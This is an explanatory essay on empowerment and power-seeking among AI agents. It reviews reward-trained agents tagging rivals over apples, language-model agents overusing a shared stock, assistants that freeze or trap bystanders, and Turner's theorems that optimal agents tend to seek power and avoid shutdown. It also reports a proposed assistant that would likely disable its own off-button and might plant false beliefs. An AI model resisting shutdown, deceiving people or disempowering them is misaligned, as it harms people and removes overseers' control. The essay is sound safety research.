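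Differences in what the agents sensed probably explain much of the contrast. On an empty plane, Charlesworth and Turner's agent would see nothing wherever it went, so it would have only one possible view and zero bits of empowerment. It needs neighbours to have any options, and it has most when they are close enough for a small movement to rearrange its view. An agent that senses only its own heading can turn freely when it is alone, and neighbours only pull it off course. Whether a neighbour adds options or noise can therefore depend on what the agent senses. Similarly, Klyubin and colleagues' pushable box added options only if the agent could sense it.

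The two studies differed in more than their sensors. Shah and colleagues' model also pulls each agent towards its neighbours' headings, which Charlesworth and Turner's model does not. A better test would swap the sensors within a single model.

More sensors do not always help, either. Each move in Charlesworth and Turner's experiment leads to at most 156 later positions within four steps. If an agent had so many sensors that every position gave a unique view, all five moves would score 156 (collisions aside), and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. With too few sensors, the agent can't tell different positions apart. The flock holds together only with an intermediate number of sensors, and only if the agents look far enough ahead. With shorter horizons, agents broke away more often.

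### Fighting over apples

Reward-trained agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most points. Two 2017 experiments led by researchers at the AI company DeepMind did not measure empowerment, but they are still useful because they put such agents in worlds where supply was limited and one agent could exclude another. The researchers recorded what the agents collected and how they treated each other.

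In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) designed Gathering, a game for two agents. An agent gets one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also tag the other by hitting it twice with a beam, which removes it from the game for a set time. The tagged agent can't affect anything until it returns. Tagging earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

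The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. The reward was one point per apple in every version, so this difference came from the environment, not the objective.

Scarcity led to conflict partly because tagging was worthwhile whatever the other agent did. Leibo and colleagues matched agents from the aggressive and peaceful settings against each other and compared their scores. Most of the matches in which individual and joint interests conflicted were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that tags a peaceful rival gets the apples to itself. If both agents tag, they alternate, and each gets some time alone with the apples. If only the rival tags, the peaceful agent gets no time alone. But both agents collect more when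 neither tags than when both do.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards tagged more readily, probably because tagging brings a benefit only later, when the rival is out of the way. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to tag.

Agents with larger neural networks also tagged more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a hunting game called Wolfpack, two wolves received more reward if both were near the prey when one caught it. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Raising the bonus for a joint catch, which changes the objective, also made cooperation more common. More capable agents are therefore better at learning whichever complicated behaviour is rewarded, whether it is aggressive or cooperative.

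### A resource that has to grow back

In Gathering, taking an apple today does not reduce how fast the apples grow back tomorrow. A fishery doesn't work like this, because fish that people catch cannot breed. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made regrowth depend on the apples that were left. They counted the apples within two squares of each empty spot:

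| Apples nearby | Chance that an apple grows back in one step | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 |

The waits apply only while the number of apples nearby stays the same. An agent that takes every apple in a patch destroys the patch for everyone, including itself, until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

Twelve agents trained together, each rewarded only for the apples it collected. For roughly the first 900 games, they wandered around and apples stayed plentiful. Agents could tag a rival to remove it for 25 steps, but they soon stopped doing so. As they became better at harvesting, they began to strip the map of apples about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

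After about 1,500 games, the harvest began to recover because the agents rediscovered tagging. They first tagged each other when apples were very scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful. With some agents out of the game at any moment, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled tagging, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the game. A tagged agent misses 25 steps, but a bare patch grows no more apples for the rest of the game, so tagging can leave the group with more apples.

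This solution destroyed the peace and was still wasteful. Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of taggers late in training. An agent always did better by tagging, so in equilibrium all twelve would tag, but the average harvest was highest when only five did.

Exclusion also determined who got the apples. When only one of the twelve agents could tag, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more than the others, who stripped most of the remaining map. The researchers then let all the agents tag again but used walls to divide the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. If one region was more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. This advantage disappeared when there were extra entrances or no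 walls. Three of these maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, so the inequality there came from the single entrances, not a lower supply.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the objective, because every agent had the same selfish reward. In a separate test on a smaller map, one agent with that reward learned to harvest sustainably when it was alone, so seeking as many apples as possible does not by itself lead an agent to destroy the supply. The problem starts when other agents may take the apples it leaves to help the patch recover. An agent rewarded for the group's total harvest might leave more apples, but Perolat and colleagues did not test one.

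### Language-model agents and a shared stock

Unlike the agents in the 2017 experiments, agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can talk, bargain and make rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which such agents share a resource that can run out. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each simulation has five agents, all running on the same model, that try to take as much of the resource as they can without using it up.

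Suppose five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, they can continue indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, 40 remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40, and the agents catch all of these in the third month. Each has then caught 32 tonnes, compared with 30 for an agent taking 10 a month. By the end of the fourth month, the agents taking 10 a month are ahead, with 40 tonnes each.

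Most of the models could discuss such sums but still failed to sustain the resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* reports that only the largest and most powerful ones succeeded, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between the agents was essential to success. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a baseline for comparison and does not measure what current models can do.

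These failures could occur because an agent wants more than its share, expects the others to overfish, or doesn't foresee what will happen next month. GovSim addressed the last possibility by adding to the agents' instructions the largest amount that everyone could take without reducing next month's supply. This changes neither the supply nor the agents' goals, so any improvement suggests that the agents had misjudged the consequences rather than disregarded them.

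GovSim's results are harder to connect to a training objective than those of the apple games. Perolat and colleagues' agents learned everything they did from rewards for apples. A language model already has habits from its training on text and from whatever its developer did afterwards, and the instructions then give it a role and a goal. Running five copies of one model also doesn't show how agents with different training would treat each other. To separate the effects of scarcity from those of training, researchers would have to vary the supply for the same model, then vary the training while keeping the supply and instructions the same.

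Later work has concentrated on the rules around such groups. In 2025, Hugo Dante compared language-model agents sharing a commons with and without sanctions. In 2026, Siyue Ren and colleagues proposed reputation as a remedy for collapsing cooperation, and Ryan Faulkner and colleagues studied groups with elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites all three and goes further by letting the agents change the rules of a GovSim commons. A rule can limit how much each agent takes while keeping everyone in the game, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents could reduce the total harvest only by individually holding back or by removing each other.

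## Can helping one person take options from another, and can that be prevented?

An agent that isn't trying to increase its own options can still reduce someone else's. The altruistic pendulum in Shah and colleagues' experiment helped its partner get upright, but there was no third agent who could lose options as a result. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where there is a third agent. In one of its examples, an AI scheduling assistant keeps booking a manager into the few good meeting rooms. The assistant doesn't intend to harm the rest of the staff, but they find it harder to arrange their own work.

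### Measuring a bystander's loss

The model has a user, an assistant that learns to help the user, and a bystander whose interests are not part of the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants:

*D* = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant)

*J* is the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If *D* is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander relative to the reference assistant.

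Yang and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which takes the frequencies of an agent's actions as given instead of looking for the best ones. To estimate it, their program has the bystander try each possible first action, moves everyone at random for two more steps, and records where the bystander ends up. The more the final position depends on the first action, the higher the estimate. Because the assistant also moves at random in this calculation, the estimate doesn't reflect its plans, only the effects of what it has already done, such as leaving a box in a doorway.

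### A theorem close to its assumptions

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. They call an assistant's action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's empowerment over the rest of the episode and lowers the bystander's, each by at least a set amount. Let η be the extra weight of such actions in the trained assistant's behaviour, δ the least that each one costs the bystander, and ε the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander is worse off overall if

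ηδ > ε

The theorem is little more than the observation that someone who loses more than they gain ends up with less. The definition of a trade-off includes the user's gain, but the proof doesn't use it and would work just as well for an assistant that harmed bystanders without helping anyone. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether helping a user tends to produce actions that harm bystanders.

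The proof also seems to count some losses twice, because it measures the loss from each action over the whole future. Suppose an assistant takes one bit from the bystander at each of three steps and then stops. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the bystander loses three bits in total. But its expected future is three bits worse at the first step and two bits worse at the second. Counting these as two losses of at least two bits gives a total of four bits.

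The theorem has a special case for bottlenecks. An assistant closes a bottleneck if its action leaves the bystander with fewer reachable states and less empowerment. This is a trade-off if the user gains from it, but that gain is again an assumption and may not happen. In the example of the locked door between two rooms, locking the door gave the agent with the key no new cells. Experiments are needed to find out how often helping one person harms another.

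### Four hundred small worlds

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid to find out. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander take the shortest route to their goals, and each gets a point and a new goal on arrival. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability, and in each layout they trained assistants on two separate objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment. The other, goal inference, was to work out what the user was trying to reach and help with that.

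The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, compared with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
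| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. They count any fall in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small. If an assistant's side effects helped bystanders as often as they harmed them, the rate would be about 50 per cent, so rates between 43 and 61 per cent don't show that helping a user usually harms a bystander. Where the rates were 27 and 31 per cent, most bystanders were no worse off than they would have been with a random assistant. Only the 96 per cent rate is clearly higher than we would expect if side effects were as likely to help as to harm.

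The layouts also bias the results towards finding a loss for the bystander. The program that generated them hemmed the user in with boxes at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's route. The user therefore had a lot to gain from the assistant's help, and the bystander started with a clear path that could be lost.

### Why the objective mattered

Within each row of the table, assistants with different objectives faced the same layouts, so the layouts can't explain the differences between the columns. These differences are small enough to be due to chance in the first two rows, but far too large in the last two, where the assistant could do more.

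The ability to freeze the bystander had the largest effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing the bystander removes. An assistant maximising empowerment has less reason to do this, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. One way to test this hypothesis would be to have the calculation predict the bystander's actual route instead.

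The choice of reference may also be part of the explanation. If the random assistant picks from every available action, it will sometimes freeze the bystander. This lowers the standard of comparison and makes 27 per cent look better than it is. It also makes the 96 per cent more striking, because those assistants left the bystander worse off than one that sometimes froze it at random.

More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. When assistants that maximised empowerment could move any box instead of only those next to them, the rate of harm fell from 56 to 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues think an assistant with more ways to help is less likely to choose one that happens to hurt the bystander. A simpler explanation may be that the assistant that can move any box has no body, so it can't stand in anyone's way. The layouts also differed between the two levels of capability, so this comparison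 is less clean than the one between objectives.

### How bystanders lost options

Yang and colleagues looked at recordings from the layouts where bystanders lost the most. These examples show how the losses can happen, but not how often each kind occurs.

When maximising the user's empowerment, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did not do this when inferring the user's goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though it did not do this in every training run.

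Where the assistant could move any box, the bystander started out trapped in a corner. The assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. It is unclear how this layout arose, since the program was supposed to reject layouts in which boxes cut the bystander off from its first goal. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

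The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would eventually have moved the box by accident. Yang and colleagues describe this random policy as "no assistance", even though it moves boxes. Compared with having no assistant at all, the bystander lost nothing. We might still think that the assistant should have let it out, but that is a claim about what the assistant owed the bystander.

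Most of these losses look avoidable. An assistant that stands on someone's goal could usually stand somewhere else, and moving a box out of a corner would delay its help to the user by only a step or two. Yang and colleagues say that their assistants took trade-off actions even when other actions would have helped both people. The user and the bystander were often inside the edge of the capacity region, where one can gain without the other losing. The assistant had no reason to look for such gains because its objective covered only the user.

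The design of the experiments limits how far this applies elsewhere. Looking three steps ahead is reasonable on a grid where three steps from the centre reach everything except the corners, but it would miss slower losses, such as a colleague no longer getting the experience needed for promotion. The bystanders also never adapted, whereas a real member of staff who could never get a meeting room might complain, book earlier or use an assistant too, so the losses could be smaller or lead to a contest over rooms.

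### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weights. They tested it on 110 separate layouts in which an agent had to pick up a key before it could score at its goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96 per cent). This is far above the rates for the same objective in the main experiment, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the kind of layout.

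The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. Some loss to the user is to be expected, because the assistant's time is itself rivalrous. While the assistant is moving a box for one person, it can't move one for someone else.

Yang and colleagues don't claim that equal weights are right, and they point out that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do. That would be hard for a scheduling assistant in a large company, and even harder for a robot on a busy street.

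Another problem with adding up bits is that the total doesn't depend on how they are divided between people. Maximising the total favours an even division of cells, as it did for the two agents with 16 cells to share, but it would also require taking away one person's last bit, leaving them with no choice at all, if this gave someone else slightly more than one extra bit.

### Protecting a person's last choice

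Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that gives more weight to people with fewer options. It counts everyone in the assistant's model of the world, whether or not they are its users. They start with a measure of each person's power:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²

Here *V*(*g*) is the person's chance of reaching a possible goal *g*, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. Someone who can reliably reach any of eight goals has 3 bits. Because the chances are squared, less reliable outcomes count for less. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, gives 0, since 4 × (½)² = 1.

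This is not quite empowerment, although Heitzig and Potham show that the two are closely related. Their measure allows for people's mistakes, and it calculates each person's chances by modelling how the others would behave, averaged over the goals those others might have. It would therefore not count all ten of Cohen's prisoners as free to leave, whereas we did, because we assumed for each prisoner that the other nine sat still.

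The assistant then combines everyone's power at each moment:

*U* = −(Σ 2^(−ξ*W*))^η

We can think of the sum over people as a penalty that the assistant tries to keep low. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the formula gives people with little power. The parameter η (eta), which Heitzig and Potham set slightly above 1, makes the assistant avoid periods when people have very little power, even if they have more later. With ξ = 1, their preferred value, a person adds 1 to the penalty if they have 0 bits of power, ½ if they have 1 bit, and ⅛ if they have 3.

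In one of their scenarios, an assistant divides a resource between two people. Suppose the resource is four units of money, and each unit gives its owner one bit of empowerment. This could be roughly true if people spend the money hiring others to make independent choices for them.

| Division | Sum of bits | Penalty (before applying η) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.125 + 0.50 = 0.625 |
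| 4 and 0 | 4 | 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625 |

An assistant that added up bits would have no preference between these divisions, while Heitzig and Potham's assistant would split the money evenly. Their assistant would choose an uneven split only if returns increased so steeply that half the resource was worth far less than half as much as the whole.

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. Taking someone from 1 bit to 0 raises the penalty by ½. Giving more options to someone else who already has at least 1 bit lowers the penalty by less than ½.

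This protection holds against gains to one other person, but not against gains to two. If two others each go from 1 bit to just over 2 bits, the penalty falls by more than ½, and the assistant has a reason to take the third person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the general rule that gains to *k* others who start with 1 bit each can never make up for this loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last choice against any gains to a million such others, ξ must be about 20.

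Even with ξ = 1, the formula gives very little weight to people with many options. Someone who drops from 1,024 options to 512 adds about 0.001 to the penalty, which the assistant could offset by raising someone else from 1 bit to 1.003 bits. The 2026 paper derives this type of formula from a list of conditions, including that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is always an improvement and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their conditions, especially those about inequality, may seem extreme.

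In practice, powerful customers would also have the least reason to want such an assistant, even though they could most easily afford it, because it would put little weight on serving them in particular.

Neither paper tests how the assistant would treat people whose interests conflict. The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, has one person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way. The 2026 paper has no experiments and leaves the power that people have over each other to later research. That is a large omission for a measure meant to protect people from losing power, since a landlord and a tenant might be counted as having equal numbers of options even though the landlord can evict the tenant.

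Heitzig and Potham also expect some unwelcome behaviour from their assistant. It might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate ones would lead them into a bad outcome. They suggest discouraging this by penalising differences between how people expect each other to act and how the assistant predicts they will act. The assistant would probably also disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if the button were pressed.

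### Limiting power over teammates

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. They don't try to share options out. Instead, they train each agent in a team to avoid situations where a teammate could do it serious harm. They measure a teammate's power over an agent as the amount of future reward the agent would lose if the teammate acted against it for a single step. Each agent then maximises

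task reward − λ × power

where λ (lambda) sets how much reward the agent is willing to give up for safety.

In a simple example, an agent chooses between 3 points that its partner could reduce to 0 and 2 points that its partner can't affect. The risky option is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe one when λ is above ⅓.

Li and Dennis also tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. One agent had onions, the other had tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. A shared pot was nearby, and each agent had a private pot further away. The pair could make eight soups if both used their private pots, or nine if one used the shared pot, but then its partner could ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With λ = 0.25, one version of the training reduced the agents' reward by about 10 per cent and each agent's exposure to the other by roughly 60 per cent.

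Adding private pots works like adding a second door between two rooms. Each agent has an alternative to the shared pot, so neither has to depend on the other's good behaviour. With only a shared pot, agents could reduce that dependence only by cooking less.

The penalty would not have helped Yang and colleagues' bystanders. It covers only team members and considers only effects on their rewards, so an agent could lose half its options without changing the penalty if its reward stayed the same. With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power of all the teammates over each agent, so in a team of 101, a single member who could ruin everything would count for only a hundredth as much as in a team of two. The kitchen agents also shared one reward, so the experiment tested protection against mistakes and sabotage rather than a conflict of interest.

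### When only one person can have it

A better objective can prevent losses caused by carelessness, but some options are rivalrous whatever the assistant does. Suppose two teams need the same meeting room, and each could use it for any of eight tasks that it can't do elsewhere. If the manager's team keeps the room for good, Heitzig and Potham's penalty (with ξ = 1, and before applying η) is ⅛ + 1 = 1.125. If the teams take turns, the one that waits can still do any of its tasks later. With the 1 per cent discount per step from their experiment and a wait of one step, the penalty is about 0.25. An assistant with this objective therefore has a strong reason to have the teams take turns.

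Taking turns doesn't help if only one person can ever have the thing, as with the exit from Cohen's room. If two people each stand to gain 3 bits from it, the penalty is 2 if neither gets it and 1.125 if one does. The assistant would therefore give it to one of them, but if the two start with equal power, the formula gives the same penalty whichever one gets it. The formula doesn't include promises, need or who was there first. Adding up bits instead leads to the same result.

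People's options can also conflict over things that aren't scarce. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the right to be forgotten, which lets people have information about themselves removed. One person's option to hide something is incompatible with other people's options to publish or find it. *Agentic AI* leaves open how to decide between them.

A formula would settle such cases, though not necessarily well. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to a request from someone with few options than to one from a government minister. But it would also add up the losses of everyone who might ever search for the information, and with enough such people, the total would outweigh even a request from someone with few options.

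## Do agents with unrelated goals end up competing for power?

The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments lost options because an assistant got in their way. A more general worry is that capable agents will compete even if their goals are unrelated, because power is useful for almost any goal. Empowerment is poorly suited to testing this claim because it doesn't depend on an agent's goals. Researchers have mostly used Alex Turner's measure, POWER, instead, which averages over possible goals.

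### One agent, many possible goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) model the world as a finite set of states that an agent moves between by acting. A reward function stands for a goal and gives each state a number. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its value, where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, so an agent with a higher γ is more far-sighted. The POWER of an agent in state *s* is

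POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s* with reward function *R*, and the average is over all the reward functions it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step.

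Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that must stay in one state forever expects a reward of ½ per step, so its POWER is ½. If it can choose between two states to stay in, it picks the better one, and its POWER is ⅔. With *n* such states, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), which levels off as *n* increases. Going from 16 reachable states to 32 adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.94 to 0.97, because an agent with 16 options can usually find one with a high reward.

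Turner and colleagues' theorems are about which choices are best for most goals. For example, suppose an agent reaches a fork where turning left leads to room A and turning right lets it choose between rooms B and C, and it must stay in whichever room it enters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. Room A has the highest reward in two of them, so a patient agent should turn right in the other four.

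The proof generalises this count. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of those on the left. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that makes right better. Right is therefore better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as left is. Turner and colleagues use a similar argument to show that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down, because a running agent can end up in many states and a deactivated agent can end up in only one.

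These results assume that the agent observes everything and acts optimally, and that its environment has the required symmetry. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers don't choose goals at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and shows that similar tendencies arise in many agents whose choices can be redirected towards different outcomes. Philosophers still dispute how much can be learned from such theorems. Thorstad raises five challenges to them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the general claim but doubts how much it can predict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*.

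The theorems also cover only one agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources, leaving others with less, but they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

### Why can't everyone be king?

Turner had already given an informal argument for competition in a blog post, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020). In his example, two agents, Ogre and Giant, each want only to gain power. They can still conflict, just as two people who love coffee can both want the last cup. Most things Ogre might want to do require resources. Giant guards those resources to protect its own power, so Ogre could do more if Giant were gone. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to agents with more ordinary goals, because they need resources too.

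The conjecture itself is that "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A catastrophe for someone, in Turner's sense, is anything that destroys their ability to get what they want. He bases the conjecture on two claims:

1. If people keep control of the future, they can still achieve much of what they value.
2. Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control only to gain power for its own goal.

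He allows for exceptions. An agent that best achieves its goal by doing nothing is harmless even if nobody wanted it to have that goal, and an "evil" agent that values harming people has a motive to harm them even if it doesn't seek power.

The conjecture doesn't imply that an agent with a bad goal would be safe if it had no incentive to seek power, though one reader worried that the wording suggests this. Similarly, people teleported to the Moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would survive if they had oxygen. Turner meant only that if the best way to pursue a goal is catastrophic, and the goal isn't evil, power-seeking is the reason.

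The argument about Ogre and Giant assumes rivalry instead of deriving it. If both could roam the same cells without obstructing each other, Ogre would gain nothing by getting rid of Giant. If they needed each other to row a boat, Ogre would lose options by doing so. Turner's conclusion may well be right in a world where most goals require land, energy and materials, but it depends on how scarce those are and whether agents can do more together than alone.

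### Adding up the players' POWER

Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended POWER to several players in 2021. How well you can do on a team project depends on your teammates, who might follow your every instruction or might break your knees and your laptop. Stavrianos's definition therefore holds the other players' strategies fixed:

POWER of player *i* = average over *i*'s possible goals of [the best expected reward *i* could get, given the others' strategies]

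The players act at the same time. Each knows its own goal but only the probabilities of the others' goals. A strategy specifies what a player does for each goal it might have.

Stavrianos proved that if the players' rewards always add up to a constant *c*, their POWER adds up to at least *c*, with equality only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. Each player's POWER is at least the reward it actually expects, because its best reply to the others does at least as well as whatever it is doing.
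2. The players' total POWER is therefore at least their total expected reward, which is always *c*.
3. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making a best reply for every goal it might have. This is what it means to be at a Nash equilibrium.

Total POWER is thus *c* plus the most each player could gain by changing its strategy alone. In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so *c* is 0. If both always play heads, the coins match, so Alice wins and has a POWER of 1. Bob loses, but he could win by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1 and the total is 2. If both play at random, neither can expect more than 0 by changing strategy alone, so the total is 0.

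| How often Alice plays heads | How often Bob plays heads | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player's POWER in this game depends only on how predictable the other player is. As in Cohen's room, the players' total POWER can include options that they can't all take. When both always play heads, Alice and Bob each have a way to win, but they can't both win the same round.

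The theorem doesn't quite support Stavrianos's suggestion that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them. Suppose Bob always plays heads and Alice plays at random, as in the third row. Alice notices and switches to heads every time, so she wins every round. She has taken an opportunity, but total POWER rises from 1 to 2 because she has become predictable too. The theorem shows where the total is lowest, but not that each improvement in play brings it closer to that point.

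### Is the result obvious, and does it measure power?

When Stavrianos posted the theorem online, one reader found it obvious, reasoning that if not everyone can win, playing better leaves less for the others. Turner replied that he hadn't found it obvious and at first didn't believe it, because he had expected the players' POWER in a constant-sum game to add up to the same total however they played. He was excited by the prospect of using the same notion of POWER as in the single-agent theorems to prove that, beyond some point, one agent's gain in power must be another's loss if their goals conflict. The reader reread the proof and became somewhat more enthusiastic.

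Turner's first guess shows that the result isn't trivial, but the result proves less than he hoped. At an equilibrium, each player's POWER is the reward it expects, so the claim that total POWER is constant there restates the assumption that total reward is constant. The new information is that total POWER is higher away from equilibrium.

Another reader objected that it is odd for total POWER to be greater when everyone plays badly, since nobody is better off, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that this would make a quantity that varies look constant, and that our intuitions about power are wrong here. His first point seems right, because shares of power have a fixed total by definition, as shares of liberty do. But the objection shows that high total POWER can be a sign of missed opportunities rather than of agents being able to achieve a lot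 together.

Turner also mentioned the power to change other players' strategies, which Stavrianos's definition leaves out because it takes those strategies as given. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has fewer options but can force the other to swerve.

### Conflicting payoffs without scarce resources

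Stavrianos's theorem assumes that the players' payoffs add up to a constant, not that resources are scarce. Matching pennies meets this assumption even though neither player uses anything up. Scarcity alone isn't enough for the theorem to apply, because it doesn't always make payoffs add up to a constant, as Cohen's room with its single exit shows.

Common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward, are the opposite extreme. The players' total POWER in such a game can fall short of the sum of the most each could have, although Stavrianos suspected the two would be equal. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they drive on the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. If both keep left, each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both choose sides at random, neither can expect more than ½ by changing strategy, so the total is 1. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria. Agents with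 identical goals can therefore have less POWER than they might because they fail to coordinate.

A follow-up from the same project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* (2021), looks for a measure that covers the games in between. It starts from two inequalities:

actual total payoff ≤ highest possible total ≤ sum of each player's highest possible payoff

The gap on the left is what the players lose by failing to coordinate, and the gap on the right is what they lose because they can't all have their best outcome at once. The proposed measure of alignment, α (alpha), is the highest possible total minus the sum of the individual maximums. It is 0 if all the players can have their best outcome together, and negative otherwise.

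In matching pennies, the total is always 0 and each player could get 1, so α is −2. In a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get 2 each and a lone defector gets 3, α is 4 − 6, which is also −2, even though the prisoners can both gain by cooperating and the players in matching pennies can never both gain. The two values are equal only because of how the payoffs are scaled, and as Demski points out, scaling makes no difference to the game. The follow-up also acknowledges that adding a far-fetched but hugely valuable outcome, such as winning the lottery, can change α drastically.

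The project was meant to show that POWER gets scarcer as agents' goals diverge. The follow-up proposes a way to measure this divergence but leaves its connection to POWER open.

### A human and an AI on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo looked for competition in simulations instead, and reported on the larger ones in *Instrumental convergence*. Harris and Suo (2022) call their two agents H, which represents a human, and A, which represents a powerful AI. They assume that the AI learns so much faster that the human seems to it to be standing still, so they train the agents one after the other:

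1. They draw a goal at random for each agent.
2. H learns the best way to pursue its goal while A moves at random.
3. H's behaviour is now fixed, and A learns the best way to pursue its own goal given what H does.
4. They calculate how much reward each agent can expect from every starting position, then average over many pairs of goals to get its POWER.

H's POWER in these experiments is therefore what H gets by following habits it learned before A became capable, rather than the best it could get if it adapted. This makes it a different quantity from the POWER in Stavrianos's theorem. Harris and Suo chose this set-up partly because two agents that both adapt may have several equilibria, which would leave their POWER undefined.

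Harris and Suo's first world was a three-by-three grid. The two agents could occupy the same cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 combinations of positions. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the agents' POWER across all 81. A correlation of 1 means that the agents' POWER rises and falls together, while a negative correlation means that combinations good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

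When the agents always had the same goal, the correlation was necessarily 1 because they received identical rewards. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and H in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because A was better at pursuing their shared goal and could make better use of the centre.

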